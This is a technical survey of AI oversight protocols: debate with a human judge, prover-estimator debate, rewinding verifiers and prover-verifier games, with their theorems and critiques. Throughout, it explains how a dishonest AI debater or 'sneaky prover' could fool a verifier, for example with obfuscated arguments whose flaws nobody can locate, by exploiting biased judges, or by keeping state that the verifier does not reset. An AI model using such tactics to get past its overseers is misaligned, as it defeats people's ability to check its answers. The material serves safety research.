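According to the 2026 paper, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits when the computation has no oracle and is written as a circuit of a million logic gates. Twenty of those bits identify the gate that B disputes, and the other three are A's claimed values for that gate and its two inputs. No protocol in this model can do much better on a function that depends on a million input bits, because the judge must then read at least about 20 bits.

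The 2023 paper calls this kind of debate "debate with cross-examination". The judge can read selected parts of the transcript, and the parties can question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate. With a language model, questioning a copy can mean asking the same model again after removing earlier messages from its context. Barnes and colleagues introduced the technique after running debates between people about physics puzzles, in which dishonest debaters used vague wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. Questioning a copy from an earlier point in the debate forces a debater to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself.

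Without cross-examination, B can still narrow down the dispute. A states the complete memory contents of the computation at its halfway point, and B says whether the error lies in the first or second half. They repeat this on the chosen half, and twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one, which the judge checks. B must respond in every round and still has to locate the error, and choosing the wrong half can leave A defending a correct part of the computation.

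Locating errors may be harder for people than the theory suggests. In informal trials of the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues had the impression that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack a misleading argument than when they made their own case. Their later rules had both sides present an argument and attack the other's. This impression matters here because an honest B is always attacking when A is wrong.

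### The rule after training

During training, the two models play against each other. A's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and B's is the probability that it rejects, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. The definition guarantees that the side with the right answer has an efficient strategy with an expected payoff above one half against any opponent.

Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the debate but remove the human judge. Users trust A's answer as long as B points out no flaw, just as the answer would stand in training. But nobody checks B's objections, so a groundless one, which would fail in training, is enough to make users distrust a correct answer. The paper doesn't specify what should happen next, so the harm from a groundless objection depends on whether the user calls in a person, asks again or abandons the task.

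### When people disagree

The protocol so far assumes that each question to the human oracle has one fixed answer. For questions on which people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the answer as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. The result of the computation is then also random, and is "yes" with probability at least 2/3 if the claim is true and less than 1/3 if it is false.

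A debater could now misstate many probabilities by amounts too small to detect, and over a long computation these could add up. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. Write M^O for the computation M run with oracle O. It is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′,

maxₓ |Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max_z |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]|.

So if the probability of "yes" changes by at most δ for every question z, the probability that the whole computation outputs "yes" changes by less than Kδ. This condition limits the effect of slightly changing the probabilities of all the answers, while Chen and colleagues' robustness condition limits the effect of completely changing a few answers.

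The 2024 conference version of the paper contrasts an average of many answers with the odd-or-even computation. Suppose 1,000 people have fixed opinions, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The average hardly changes, but the odd-or-even result is wrong about 43% of the time.

The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and plays one round for each step of the computation.

1. A states the probability p that the next entry in the transcript is 1, given the earlier entries on which it depends.
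2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using separate copies of the debaters so that neither can adjust its number to the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part.
3. A writes 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. B lets the entry stand or stops the debate.
5. If B stops it, the judge collects r = 192d² log 100 human answers to the disputed question. The judge rejects A's claim if the share of "yes" answers differs from p by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise accepts it.
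6. If B never stops the debate, the judge outputs the last entry.

The draw in the second step is fair if at least one debater is honest, because adding any independent number to a uniformly random one and keeping only the fractional part gives another uniformly random number.

If B doesn't object, A's transcript stands here too, but it may end in "no". Because the computation is random, an honest A with a true claim can lose this way up to about a third of the time. B can object only once, because an objection ends the debate. If the judge finds that the probability B objected to is close enough, A wins, even if another entry was badly wrong.

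In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A leaves out one study, stating a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If B objects, human raters assess the study. With K = 1, the tolerance 1/(4d) is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, so A's claim stands if 75.1% of the raters see a flaw but not if 75.5% do.

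The theorem guarantees completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. An honest A wins with a true claim at least 60% of the time, and no A can win with a false claim more than 40% of the time. Most of that 40% comes from the computation, which can output a wrong "yes" with probability up to 1/3. The proof adds 1/150 for small misstatements that B may miss and 3/50 for sampling errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over 231 debates brings both error probabilities below 1%.

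The authors also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explains that these are probabilities of success. On this reading, each number is the chance that the right side wins, which makes the symmetry of the definition easy to see.

### Twenty million answers to one question

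The number of human answers depends on K but not on the length of the computation. With K = 1, d is 150. The proof's probability bounds use natural logarithms, so

r = 192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge needs this many answers to a single question to settle one objection. If K is 10, the number is about 2 billion. For the million-step computation, asking a person every question directly would take at most a million answers, about a twentieth as many. With the published constants, then, settling an objection takes less human work than running the computation once only if the computation asks more than about 20 million questions. The judge needs no human answers if B stays silent or if the disputed step is purely mechanical.

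These constants are not optimised, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the judge the same accuracy with about 3.3 million answers, a sixth as many. The Lean version has different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust if they are unsure. The Lean version also takes its random numbers from outside the debate instead of from the debaters. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description published with the code, it counts only oracle queries when measuring efficiency. The theorem is more useful as evidence that human effort need not grow with the computation than as an estimate of how many raters a real debate would need.

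### What the guarantee depends on

B must be able and willing to object when A is wrong. Besides their objection about equal ability and truthfulness, Chen and colleagues doubt that debaters will have the right incentives. The 2023 theorem partly addresses the point about ability, because the honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, provided the honest side can carry out the original computation with modest overhead. The training game addresses incentives by rewarding B for exposing errors. But the theorem proves only that a winning strategy exists, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise an honest debater only "if training succeeds". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists guarantees that training will explore enough strategies among the things debate still needs.

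*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post that shares authors with the 2023 paper, gives a historical example of the harm that can result when there is no objector. Robert Moses, who held no elected office, drafted New York state laws in which a few key phrases gave him great power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realise how much. The post suggests that a debate would add an equally skilled "anti-Robert Moses" to the drafting.

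Both debaters must also predict human judgement very accurately. In the proof, with K = 1, an honest A estimates each probability to within 1/1,200. If A is off by one percentage point on one question, B can probably defeat a true claim by objecting to that estimate. If A and B are copies of one model and make the same mistaken prediction, B has no reason to object, and the mistake stands. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that pretrained models already contain a great deal of information about human judgement and would gain more in training. They concede that their theoretical model may overstate how accurate AI systems are, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

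Adding more raters won't correct errors in human judgement if most people make the same mistake. The 2023 theorem allows for random variation between people but not for questions that they systematically get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a protocol in which A can win only with an argument that still holds when a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. This puts a heavier burden on A, since an argument that depends on a few crucial judgements no longer suffices. Wei Dai objected in a comment that nobody can measure ε by experiment for questions whose true answers are unknown.

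Finally, there must be a complete argument that people could check step by step, at least in principle. Critics can object that some of an AI system's reasoning may have no such form. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* replies with the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a simple standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so the version that people can check should be at most polynomially longer. This reply doesn't fully meet the objection. People could check a record of a neural network's arithmetic line by line and confirm that the network produced its answer, but they still wouldn't know whether the answer was right.

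According to the post, even a polynomial slowdown can be far too much. If the human-checkable version needed the square of the number of steps, a million steps would become a trillion, too many for A to write out. A could instead state only the short version and expand whichever step B disputes, but A could then win with a false argument whose error neither debater can locate, because B's silence counts as acceptance.

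## Prover-estimator debate: who loses when nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that it contains an error but neither can find it. A dishonest debater can build such arguments when it states only the main parts of a long argument and expands whichever part its opponent disputes.

### A factor that nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, because standard tests detect that a number has factors without finding them. Nobody has published the factors, and no known method would find them in a practical amount of time.

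Suppose A claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A splits the numbers up to its square root, where the smaller factor must lie, into eight intervals and claims for each one that it contains no factor. B knows that exactly one of these eight claims is false, but not which. B must pick one interval, which A then splits into eight smaller ones. This repeats for about 340 rounds, until a single number is left and a person divides RSA-2048 by it. The division leaves a remainder unless B picked the interval containing the factor in every round, so A almost certainly wins. If B could reliably pick the right interval, it could factor RSA-2048.

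If B could instead win just by saying that there is an error somewhere, a dishonest B could defeat a correct argument too. In Barnes and Christiano's version of the example, the honest debater cites a test that finds the number composite and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater replies that some step of the proof is wrong but that it can't tell which. In both debates, one side says every step is correct, while the other gives each step a small chance of being wrong. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct, whichever side is honest.

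Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring to defeat debate, since an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that the proof about the test is much easier to check than the search for a factor. They worried more about the debates they ran between people on physics puzzles, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. Their method starts with an answer that may be false. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has a stock of false subclaims to build on.

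The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is still small enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

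### B estimates and A has to find the mistake

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives B, the estimator, an easier task. B only has to assign probabilities to the subclaims and no longer has to say which one is false. A, the prover, has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

The protocol's designers corrected it in July 2026. The corrected debate has d levels, and each level splits a claim into q subclaims. The designer also chooses a number ρ that sets how fragile an argument may be.

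1. A answers the question yes or no, and B states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. A earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches its answer.
2. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
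3. B gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted program draws one combination using B's probabilities and applies the rule. The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
5. If A said "too low", it earns the result minus B's earlier probability for the claim, multiplied by 1/ρᵏ, where k falls from d at the first level to 1 at the last. If A said "too high", it earns the negative of that amount, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing.
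6. A picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. B's probability for it carries over.
7. After the last level, A says once more whether B's probability is too low or too high, and a person judges the claim. A earns or loses the full difference between the person's judgement and B's probability.

B loses whatever A earns. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the weights are 1/256 for the opening answer, then 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the three levels, and 1 for the human judgement.

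In the factoring example, B gives a probability of 0 that the number is prime, so A earns nothing for its opening answer. B then says that exactly one of the eight intervals contains a factor, with each equally likely, so it gives a probability of 7/8 to each of A's eight claims that an interval has no factor. A picks an interval and says that 7/8 is too low. If A knows no more than B about where the factor is, the interval has no factor seven times out of eight, and B's estimate is too low by 1/8. One time in eight it does have a factor, and the estimate is too high by 7/8. These errors cancel out on average. B spreads its doubt evenly again at each later level, and A's expected total stays at about zero.

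A gets nothing for its false answer, even though nobody has found the flaw. A has to find an error in B's probabilities, and it loses if neither side finds anything. Under the older rule, B lost unless it found the flaw.

### Why the argument must be stable

An honest A must be able to beat a B that lies. Suppose the right answer is yes, A says so, and B gives that answer a probability of 0. A loses its opening 1/256. A splits the claim into eight true subclaims. The claim holds if at least seven of them are true.

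To stay consistent with its lie, B has to say that at least two of the eight subclaims are false. It claims it can't tell which two, so it gives each subclaim a probability of 3/4, which is off by only 1/4. If B continues this way, its errors fall to 1/16 at the second level and 1/64 at the third, where a person confirms that the subclaim is true. A then earns 1/64, four times what it lost at the start. If B gives up the lie earlier, its new estimates contradict its old one and A earns the same 1/64.

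The table compares this with a rule that requires all eight subclaims to be true, using the same weights. Under that rule, B needs only one false subclaim to support its lie, so it can spread the lie across the subclaims in smaller amounts.

| B's last false estimate | Weight of the next check | B's error, seven of eight needed | A earns | B's error, all eight needed | A earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
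| The original question | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |
| A first-level subclaim | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 1/128 |
| A second-level subclaim | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/256 |
| A third-level subclaim | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 1/512 |

Under the stricter rule, B does best by lying until the end. A then earns 1/512, less than the 1/256 it would have earned against an honest B.

Stability is the property that separates the two rules. Let M be the rule that combines the subclaims' answers, and let z be the list of correct answers. M is ρ-stable at z if, for every ε and every probability distribution D over lists of answers in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

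Pr[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε, where z′ is drawn from D.

For the seven-of-eight rule, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 8ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 4ε, and ρ is 4. If all eight must be true, ρ is 8. Complexity theorists call the smallest possible ρ the rule's fractional block sensitivity.

The corrected definition covers distributions in which the errors are linked. The 2025 definition considered only small changes to the probability of each subclaim *given the answers to the earlier ones*, and it required the resulting error in the main claim to be smaller than the errors in the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which 90% belief in each subclaim leads to, say, 95% belief in the main claim.

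Suppose a claim holds if most of its nine subclaims are true, and all nine are true. If B gives each subclaim an independent 10% chance of being false, the main claim has only about a 0.09% chance of being false. But B can instead assign an 18% chance to five of the nine, chosen at random, being false together. Each subclaim still has a 10% chance of being false, but the main claim now has an 18% chance. The old definition did not limit such a B, because once a few subclaims have come out false, B's probabilities for the rest are off by far more than 10%. The new definition does limit it, and ρ for this rule is 9/5. With linked errors, ρ can't be below 1 for any rule whose result depends on its subclaims, so a lie need not shrink as it moves up the argument. The corrected protocol allows for this by making the rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

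### The two halves of the theorem

Completeness requires that the argument be ρ-stable at every split and that A be able to give the correct answer to every subclaim that can come up. If each condition holds for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions, an honest A can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them against any B, even one with unlimited computing power.

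The condition on A's knowledge rules out a trick that Irving described in the comments on the 2025 post. A debater could encode a question with polynomials, much as the protocol for unsatisfiable formulas does, and so produce a huge number of subclaims that all support one another. The argument would look stable, but A wouldn't know whether the subclaims were true.

Soundness needs neither condition. For every strategy A might use and every η > 0, there is a strategy for B that keeps A's expected reward, averaged over the questions, below

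p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where p is the fraction of questions that A answers correctly. A can break its false arguments into unstable pieces that nobody can evaluate, and the bound still holds.

This soundness is weaker than the graph protocol's, which limits the chance of false acceptance for each false claim separately. Here the limit applies to an average over many questions, so A may do well on one false answer if it does badly on others.

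With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest A earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. The theorem caps the reward of a prover that is right 90% of the time at 0.9/256 + η. η must be below 0.1/256, or about 0.0004, to guarantee that this prover earns less than one that is always right.

A small η requires a large amount of computation from B. The proof limits the size of B's strategy to a constant times

q · 2³ᑫ · n · d²/η²,

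where n is the length of the question and B can consult A's strategy at every step. With eight subclaims per level, three levels and η = 0.1/256, this comes to about 8 quadrillion times n, before the unknown constant. Adding a fourth level makes the guaranteed reward four times smaller, so η must also be four times smaller, and the bound grows about 28-fold. B may need much less than this, since the designers have not proved a matching lower limit. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe B's computing needs as comparable to A's. That is true in the sense that the cost does not explode with the length of the question, but for the example above it gives little practical comfort.

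Finding such a B is a separate problem. The proof starts with a B that gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever A has a test that can tell B's probabilities from the truth by more than a small margin, the proof adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments no such test is left, which keeps B's strategy compact. But nobody could carry out this procedure, because every adjustment uses the true answers, which are infeasible to compute. Training would have to find a good B in some other way, and the first attempt to train language models with this protocol failed.

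Successful training should lead A to answer correctly. Suppose A commits to a strategy first and B then responds almost as well as it can. Suppose also that each completeness condition fails on at most 1% of the questions, and that η and each side's shortfall from its best play are below 1% of A's guaranteed reward. Then A answers fewer than 5% of the questions wrongly. The designers therefore recommend updating B several times for each update to A. They also suggest that an overseer can tell from A's average reward whether training has succeeded. But a high reward is good evidence only if B is strong, because a dishonest A could earn as much against a weak B.

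### True arguments that lose

An honest B facing an obfuscated argument can say that one of the eight subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. A dishonest B can say exactly the same about a fragile true argument. The protocol gives A little or nothing in both cases, so it avoids rewarding false arguments whose flaws nobody can find, but it also leaves some true arguments unrewarded.

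In the table, A was right and all of its subclaims were true, yet it earned only 1/512 under the rule that required all eight. This is half of what an honest prover should earn with ρ = 4, and about what the theorem allows a prover that is right half the time. The gap widens with depth, so with ten levels instead of three, A would earn only 1/256 of what an honest prover should.

The designer could set ρ to 8 to protect such arguments, but the guaranteed reward would then fall from 1/256 to 1/4,096. Distinguishing the 90% prover from the perfect one would require an η sixteen times smaller and, by the formula, 256 times as much computation from B. With ρ = 8, the protocol also loses its advantage over random checking. Three levels of eight subclaims produce 512 final claims, so a B that picks a path at random finds a single false one in one of every 512 debates on average. The designers put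 the reward gap between honest and dishonest provers on the order of 1/ρᵈ, which is 1/64 for ρ = 4 but the same 1/512 for ρ = 8.

A mathematical proof is the extreme case because every step has to be right. If A repeatedly halves a proof of about a million steps, ρ is 2 at each of 20 levels, and an honest A is guaranteed only about half a millionth of a point. The designers suggest that debaters could write proofs of such claims for the program Lean to check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on looser evidence.

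Looser evidence can make a stable argument if there is enough of it. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a construction, based on John von Neumann's use of majority votes to correct errors, that produces a stable argument whenever the basic claims have enough independent support. They proved this under the 2025 definition. Under the corrected one, a majority vote still keeps ρ below 2 when all the subclaims are true, however many there are, whereas requiring every subclaim to hold would make ρ equal to the number of subclaims. Somebody still has to know that the pieces of evidence are independent, and they leave open whether a human judge, given three pieces of evidence for a claim, could tell whether they are.

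### When a missing assumption causes false acceptance instead

The single-prover proofs of Chen and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, robustness, but there it protects soundness. It makes a random sample of the answers likely to expose a false claim. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), keeps the random sample but lets the verifier rewind the prover.

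The verifier controls the machine that runs the prover. It saves the model's state once the model has fixed its answers and restores that state before each question, so the model can't adapt an answer to the other questions. This replaces the hash functions in the earlier argument system. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. In the experiment, a small classifier classified a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million such classifications, of which the verifier checked only about 76.

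Guan and colleagues could calculate how robust each computation was because they had all the answers. At the smallest size, they also kept only images for which flipping an eighth of the answers would not change the result. An overseer who can ask only 76 questions cannot calculate this robustness. If 49.9% of the judgements favour a digit, a prover needs to falsify only a little over 0.1% of all judgements to change the result, and a sample of 76 will miss every false one about 93% of the time.

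Fragility helps whichever party supplies numbers that nobody fully checks. A single prover can hide a lie in a few answers, so wrongly assuming robustness leads to false acceptance. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator, B, supplies the numbers and can hide a lie in many small errors, so wrongly assuming stability leads to false rejection.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily an overseer would notice them. When a computation is less robust than expected, a false claim passes the same checks as a true one, so the overseer sees nothing unusual. When arguments are less stable than expected, A's average reward is too low. The overseer can't tell the cause from the low reward alone, because A may also be giving wrong answers, but in either case has reason not to rely on A's answers.

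### Was obfuscation always a completeness problem?

Beth Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but said it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau asked whether this was because she had known all along that obfuscated arguments threatened only completeness, or because B's winning strategy needed too much computation to be useful in practice. In the first case, he said, the result should still be news to most people who knew of the problem.

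Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post, and that the problem had always been completeness. An overseer could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also ignore honest arguments that look the same.

The original post supports this reading, since it describes the problem as being unable to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. The new protocol still improves on ignoring suspicious arguments, because it rewards some arguments that are too large for random checks, provided they are stable. Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment, and the post itself says it doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

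Barnes hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would be able to locate any flaw in an argument. For example, the proof that a primality test works depends on every step, but debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right. They have no comparable way to locate a flaw in the search for factors. Prover-estimator debate does not use this difference, so it treats the two arguments alike if they are equally unstable.

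Experiments are needed to find out how often stable arguments exist. Pfau proposed a debate about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in which the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, but Pfau couldn't say what such evidence would look like in the textbook case.

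### A stronger prover and a biased judge

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't. In the factoring example, A might have made the number by multiplying two primes that B doesn't know, so B spreads its doubt evenly. A can then steer the debate towards the true factor by saying each time that B's probability is too high. When the person finds the factor, B's probability that there is none is close to 1, so A earns almost a full point by refuting its own answer, far more than honesty guarantees.

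The theorem excludes this because B can consult A's strategy and so can use whatever A knows. Irving replied that A and B are meant to have the same set of heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If B can also see A's reasoning or context, A shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from it. Irving conceded that this fails if A is a stronger or very different model, and said that any result of this kind needs B to know what A knows. An overseer therefore can't expect the guarantee to hold with a weak, trusted model as the estimator for a much stronger prover.

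Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges. Suppose people consistently rate negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding ones as probable. A writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it can word them to make people's judgements contradict one another. If B predicts those judgements, its estimates become inconsistent and A earns points. If B keeps its estimates consistent, it disagrees with the person who judges at the end and loses points.

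Irving accepted much of this. Debate is a shortcut for a much larger computation built from human judgements, and if people are systematically biased, that computation may give bad answers even when run in full. Protocols that tolerate a limited share of wrong human answers might help with some kinds of bias. Irving called the problem a big one and gave automated safety research as an example, because many organisations plan to use these oversight methods there and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

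## Mathematical results on provers and verifiers that learn

In all the protocols so far, a designer wrote the verifier's checks and proved theorems about them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the verifier in classical theory as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Nobody can write such an algorithm to decide whether a legal argument holds, or whether a program does what a customer asked for in plain English. A prover-verifier game instead trains a neural network to do the checking. This verifier learns from examples which claims to accept, while a second network, the prover, learns to convince it. Soundness and completeness then depend on what the verifier has learned.

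### Two goals and two losses

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They state their goals in terms of recall, the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. The first goal, the "possibility of perfect recall", corresponds to completeness and means that some prover can help the verifier to accept every true claim. The second, the "guarantee of perfect precision", corresponds to soundness and means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim.

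The prover sees a case x and sends a single message z. The verifier then gives a probability p(yes | x, z) that the answer is yes. Training adjusts each network to reduce its own loss:

- Verifier's loss: the average of −log p(correct answer | x, z).
- Prover's loss: the average of −log p(yes | x, z).

The verifier does well when it gives the correct answer a high probability. The prover does well when the verifier gives "yes" a high probability, whether or not the claim is true. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the claim is true and works against it when the claim is false.

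In one of the paper's test tasks, the claim is that a small image contains a blue plus sign. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so the prover tells it where to look. If there is no blue plus, the trained prover sends the location of the patch that looks most like one.

### Who commits first

A strategy is a complete rule for what to send or accept. Anil and colleagues considered eight orders in which the prover and verifier could choose their strategies and the case could become known. For each order, they asked what happens at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. When one side chooses first, taking the other's best reply into account, the result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

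| Order | Is every sound and complete pair an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, case | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, case, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then case | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, case | No | No | The prover says nothing useful |
| Prover, case, verifier | No | No | The verifier checks nothing |
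| Case, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier checks nothing |
| Case, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier checks nothing |
| Case, then both at once | No | No | The verifier checks nothing |

Suppose the verifier commits to a rule before the prover chooses its message. If some message can get a false claim past the rule, the prover will send it and the verifier's loss will rise. The loss will also rise if the rule rejects a true claim no matter what the prover sends. Only a sound and complete rule has zero loss. Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier can choose at least one such rule, so a verifier that anticipates the prover's reply will do so. Interactive proofs have the same order, since a cheating prover may know the verifier's program.

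If the case is revealed before the verifier chooses its rule, the best rule is a constant, either "always yes" if the claim is true or "always no" if it is false. This rule has zero loss on that case, but it involves no checking and would be useless on the next one.

The order in which the prover commits first fails because the prover can do better by sending an uninformative message. In the paper's example, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the verifier sees only the prover's message, and the prover always argues that the input is 1. If the prover sends the true input, the verifier learns to believe it and gives "yes" a probability of 0 whenever the input is 0, so the prover's loss is infinite in half the cases. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can only guess, so it gives "yes" a probability of one half and the prover's loss is −log₂(1/2) = 1.

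This would happen even if the loss were finite. If the verifier gave "yes" a probability of 99% or 1% instead of 100% or 0%, the informative prover's loss would still be about 3.3. The logarithm is the cause, because a near-certain defeat raises the loss much more than a near-certain win lowers it, even though the verifier's average probability of "yes" is one half under both strategies. A prover whose loss was the probability of rejection would be indifferent between the two strategies.

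When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck with the prover sending meaningless messages and the verifier ignoring them, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

Anil and colleagues trained both networks together anyway, because Stackelberg equilibria are expensive to compute, and then tested the result. They froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it. They also searched directly for messages that would make the verifier say yes. In the blue-plus task, the frozen verifier accepted every true claim. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by the directly optimised messages. A verifier that had trained with a purely cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper's tables label these figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts true claims can't have a precision of zero. The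 captions also call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits.)

The 99% comes from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier did best on this kind of test. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that the verifier might accept some false proof that their search was too weak to find.

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) object to the assumption that a perfect rule exists. They point out that many classification problems have no perfectly sound and complete strategy if the prover's message must be short.

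### When the prover also chooses the answer

A language model that solves a maths problem chooses both an answer and an argument for it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to this situation in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their prover π reads a problem x and writes a solution π(x), which contains reasoning and a final answer. The verifier gives the solution a score v between 0 and 1. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right.

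- Completeness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same model family and every problem x, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness here describes the trained prover that people will use, not just some honest prover. This is more useful but harder to achieve, because a single wrong answer violates it. Soundness is narrower than before. Kirchner and colleagues wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, design and training, so they excluded all other provers. A verifier could meet their definition and still accept wrong solutions from a larger model. It could also accept invalid reasoning that ends in the right answer, because correctness depends only on the answer.

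During training, the same model plays two provers. The helpful prover tries to write convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky prover tries to write convincing incorrect ones. The verifier's reward is highest when its scores match the actual correctness of both provers' solutions. The prover must get more reward for any solution that fits its assigned role than for any that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, it must get more reward for those the verifier scores higher.

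Kirchner and colleagues proved that an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first is equivalent to completeness and soundness, if the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. Under this assumption, if the verifier would accept a wrong solution to one problem, a sneaky prover will switch to that solution on that problem and leave everything else unchanged, so an equilibrium can't contain such a weakness. The assumption also makes the "model family" include every possible prover, so soundness in the theorem is much stronger than it would be for a family of real models.

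A real language model can't freely change its output on one problem without affecting others, and it may never find the solution that would fool the verifier. Training could therefore stop improving while weaknesses remain. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and can represent only some of the possible functions, and that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. The reward that worked best for them also breaks the first condition, because it gives a flat penalty to every solution with a below-average score, even one that fits its role. In practice, they look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

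### Separating correct answers from checkable ones

Under this definition, a prover that solves 999 of 1,000 problems and explains those 999 perfectly is still incomplete. Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that being right and being checkable are separate properties. The "legibility tax" in their title is the accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost by learning both at once.

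Kim and Lee first train a solver for accuracy alone and then leave it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions in a form the verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested this kind of division as future work. The new game has three conditions.

- Faithfulness: the translation has the same final answer as the solver's solution.
- Completeness: whenever the translation's answer is correct, the verifier gives it a score of 1.
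- Soundness: the verifier gives a score of 0 to every possible solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid arguing for it. Kim and Lee proved that the three conditions hold exactly when the players are at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first.

The theorem doesn't guarantee correct answers. If the solver is right on 60% of problems, then at equilibrium the verifier accepts 60% of the translations. It rejects the other 40% because there the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, just as the sneaky one does.

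A rejection at this equilibrium means that the answer is wrong, which wasn't true of a rejection in the graph protocol. But someone can conclude this only if they know that the solution came from the trained translator. Completeness doesn't cover solutions from other sources, so the verifier may reject one that is correct but badly explained.

The theorem also has a weakness as a model of oversight. Its proof relies on the existence of a verifier with zero loss, and gives a perfect classifier as an example. Since correctness depends only on the final answer, a perfect classifier can already identify the correct answer to every problem. With such a verifier, the translator could copy the solver's unreadable text and still meet all three conditions. Anil and colleagues' assumption suits a weak verifier better, because it requires only a rule that the verifier can carry out with a prover's help.

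### Which provers and which claims

Three other designs make different choices about which provers and which claims the guarantees cover.

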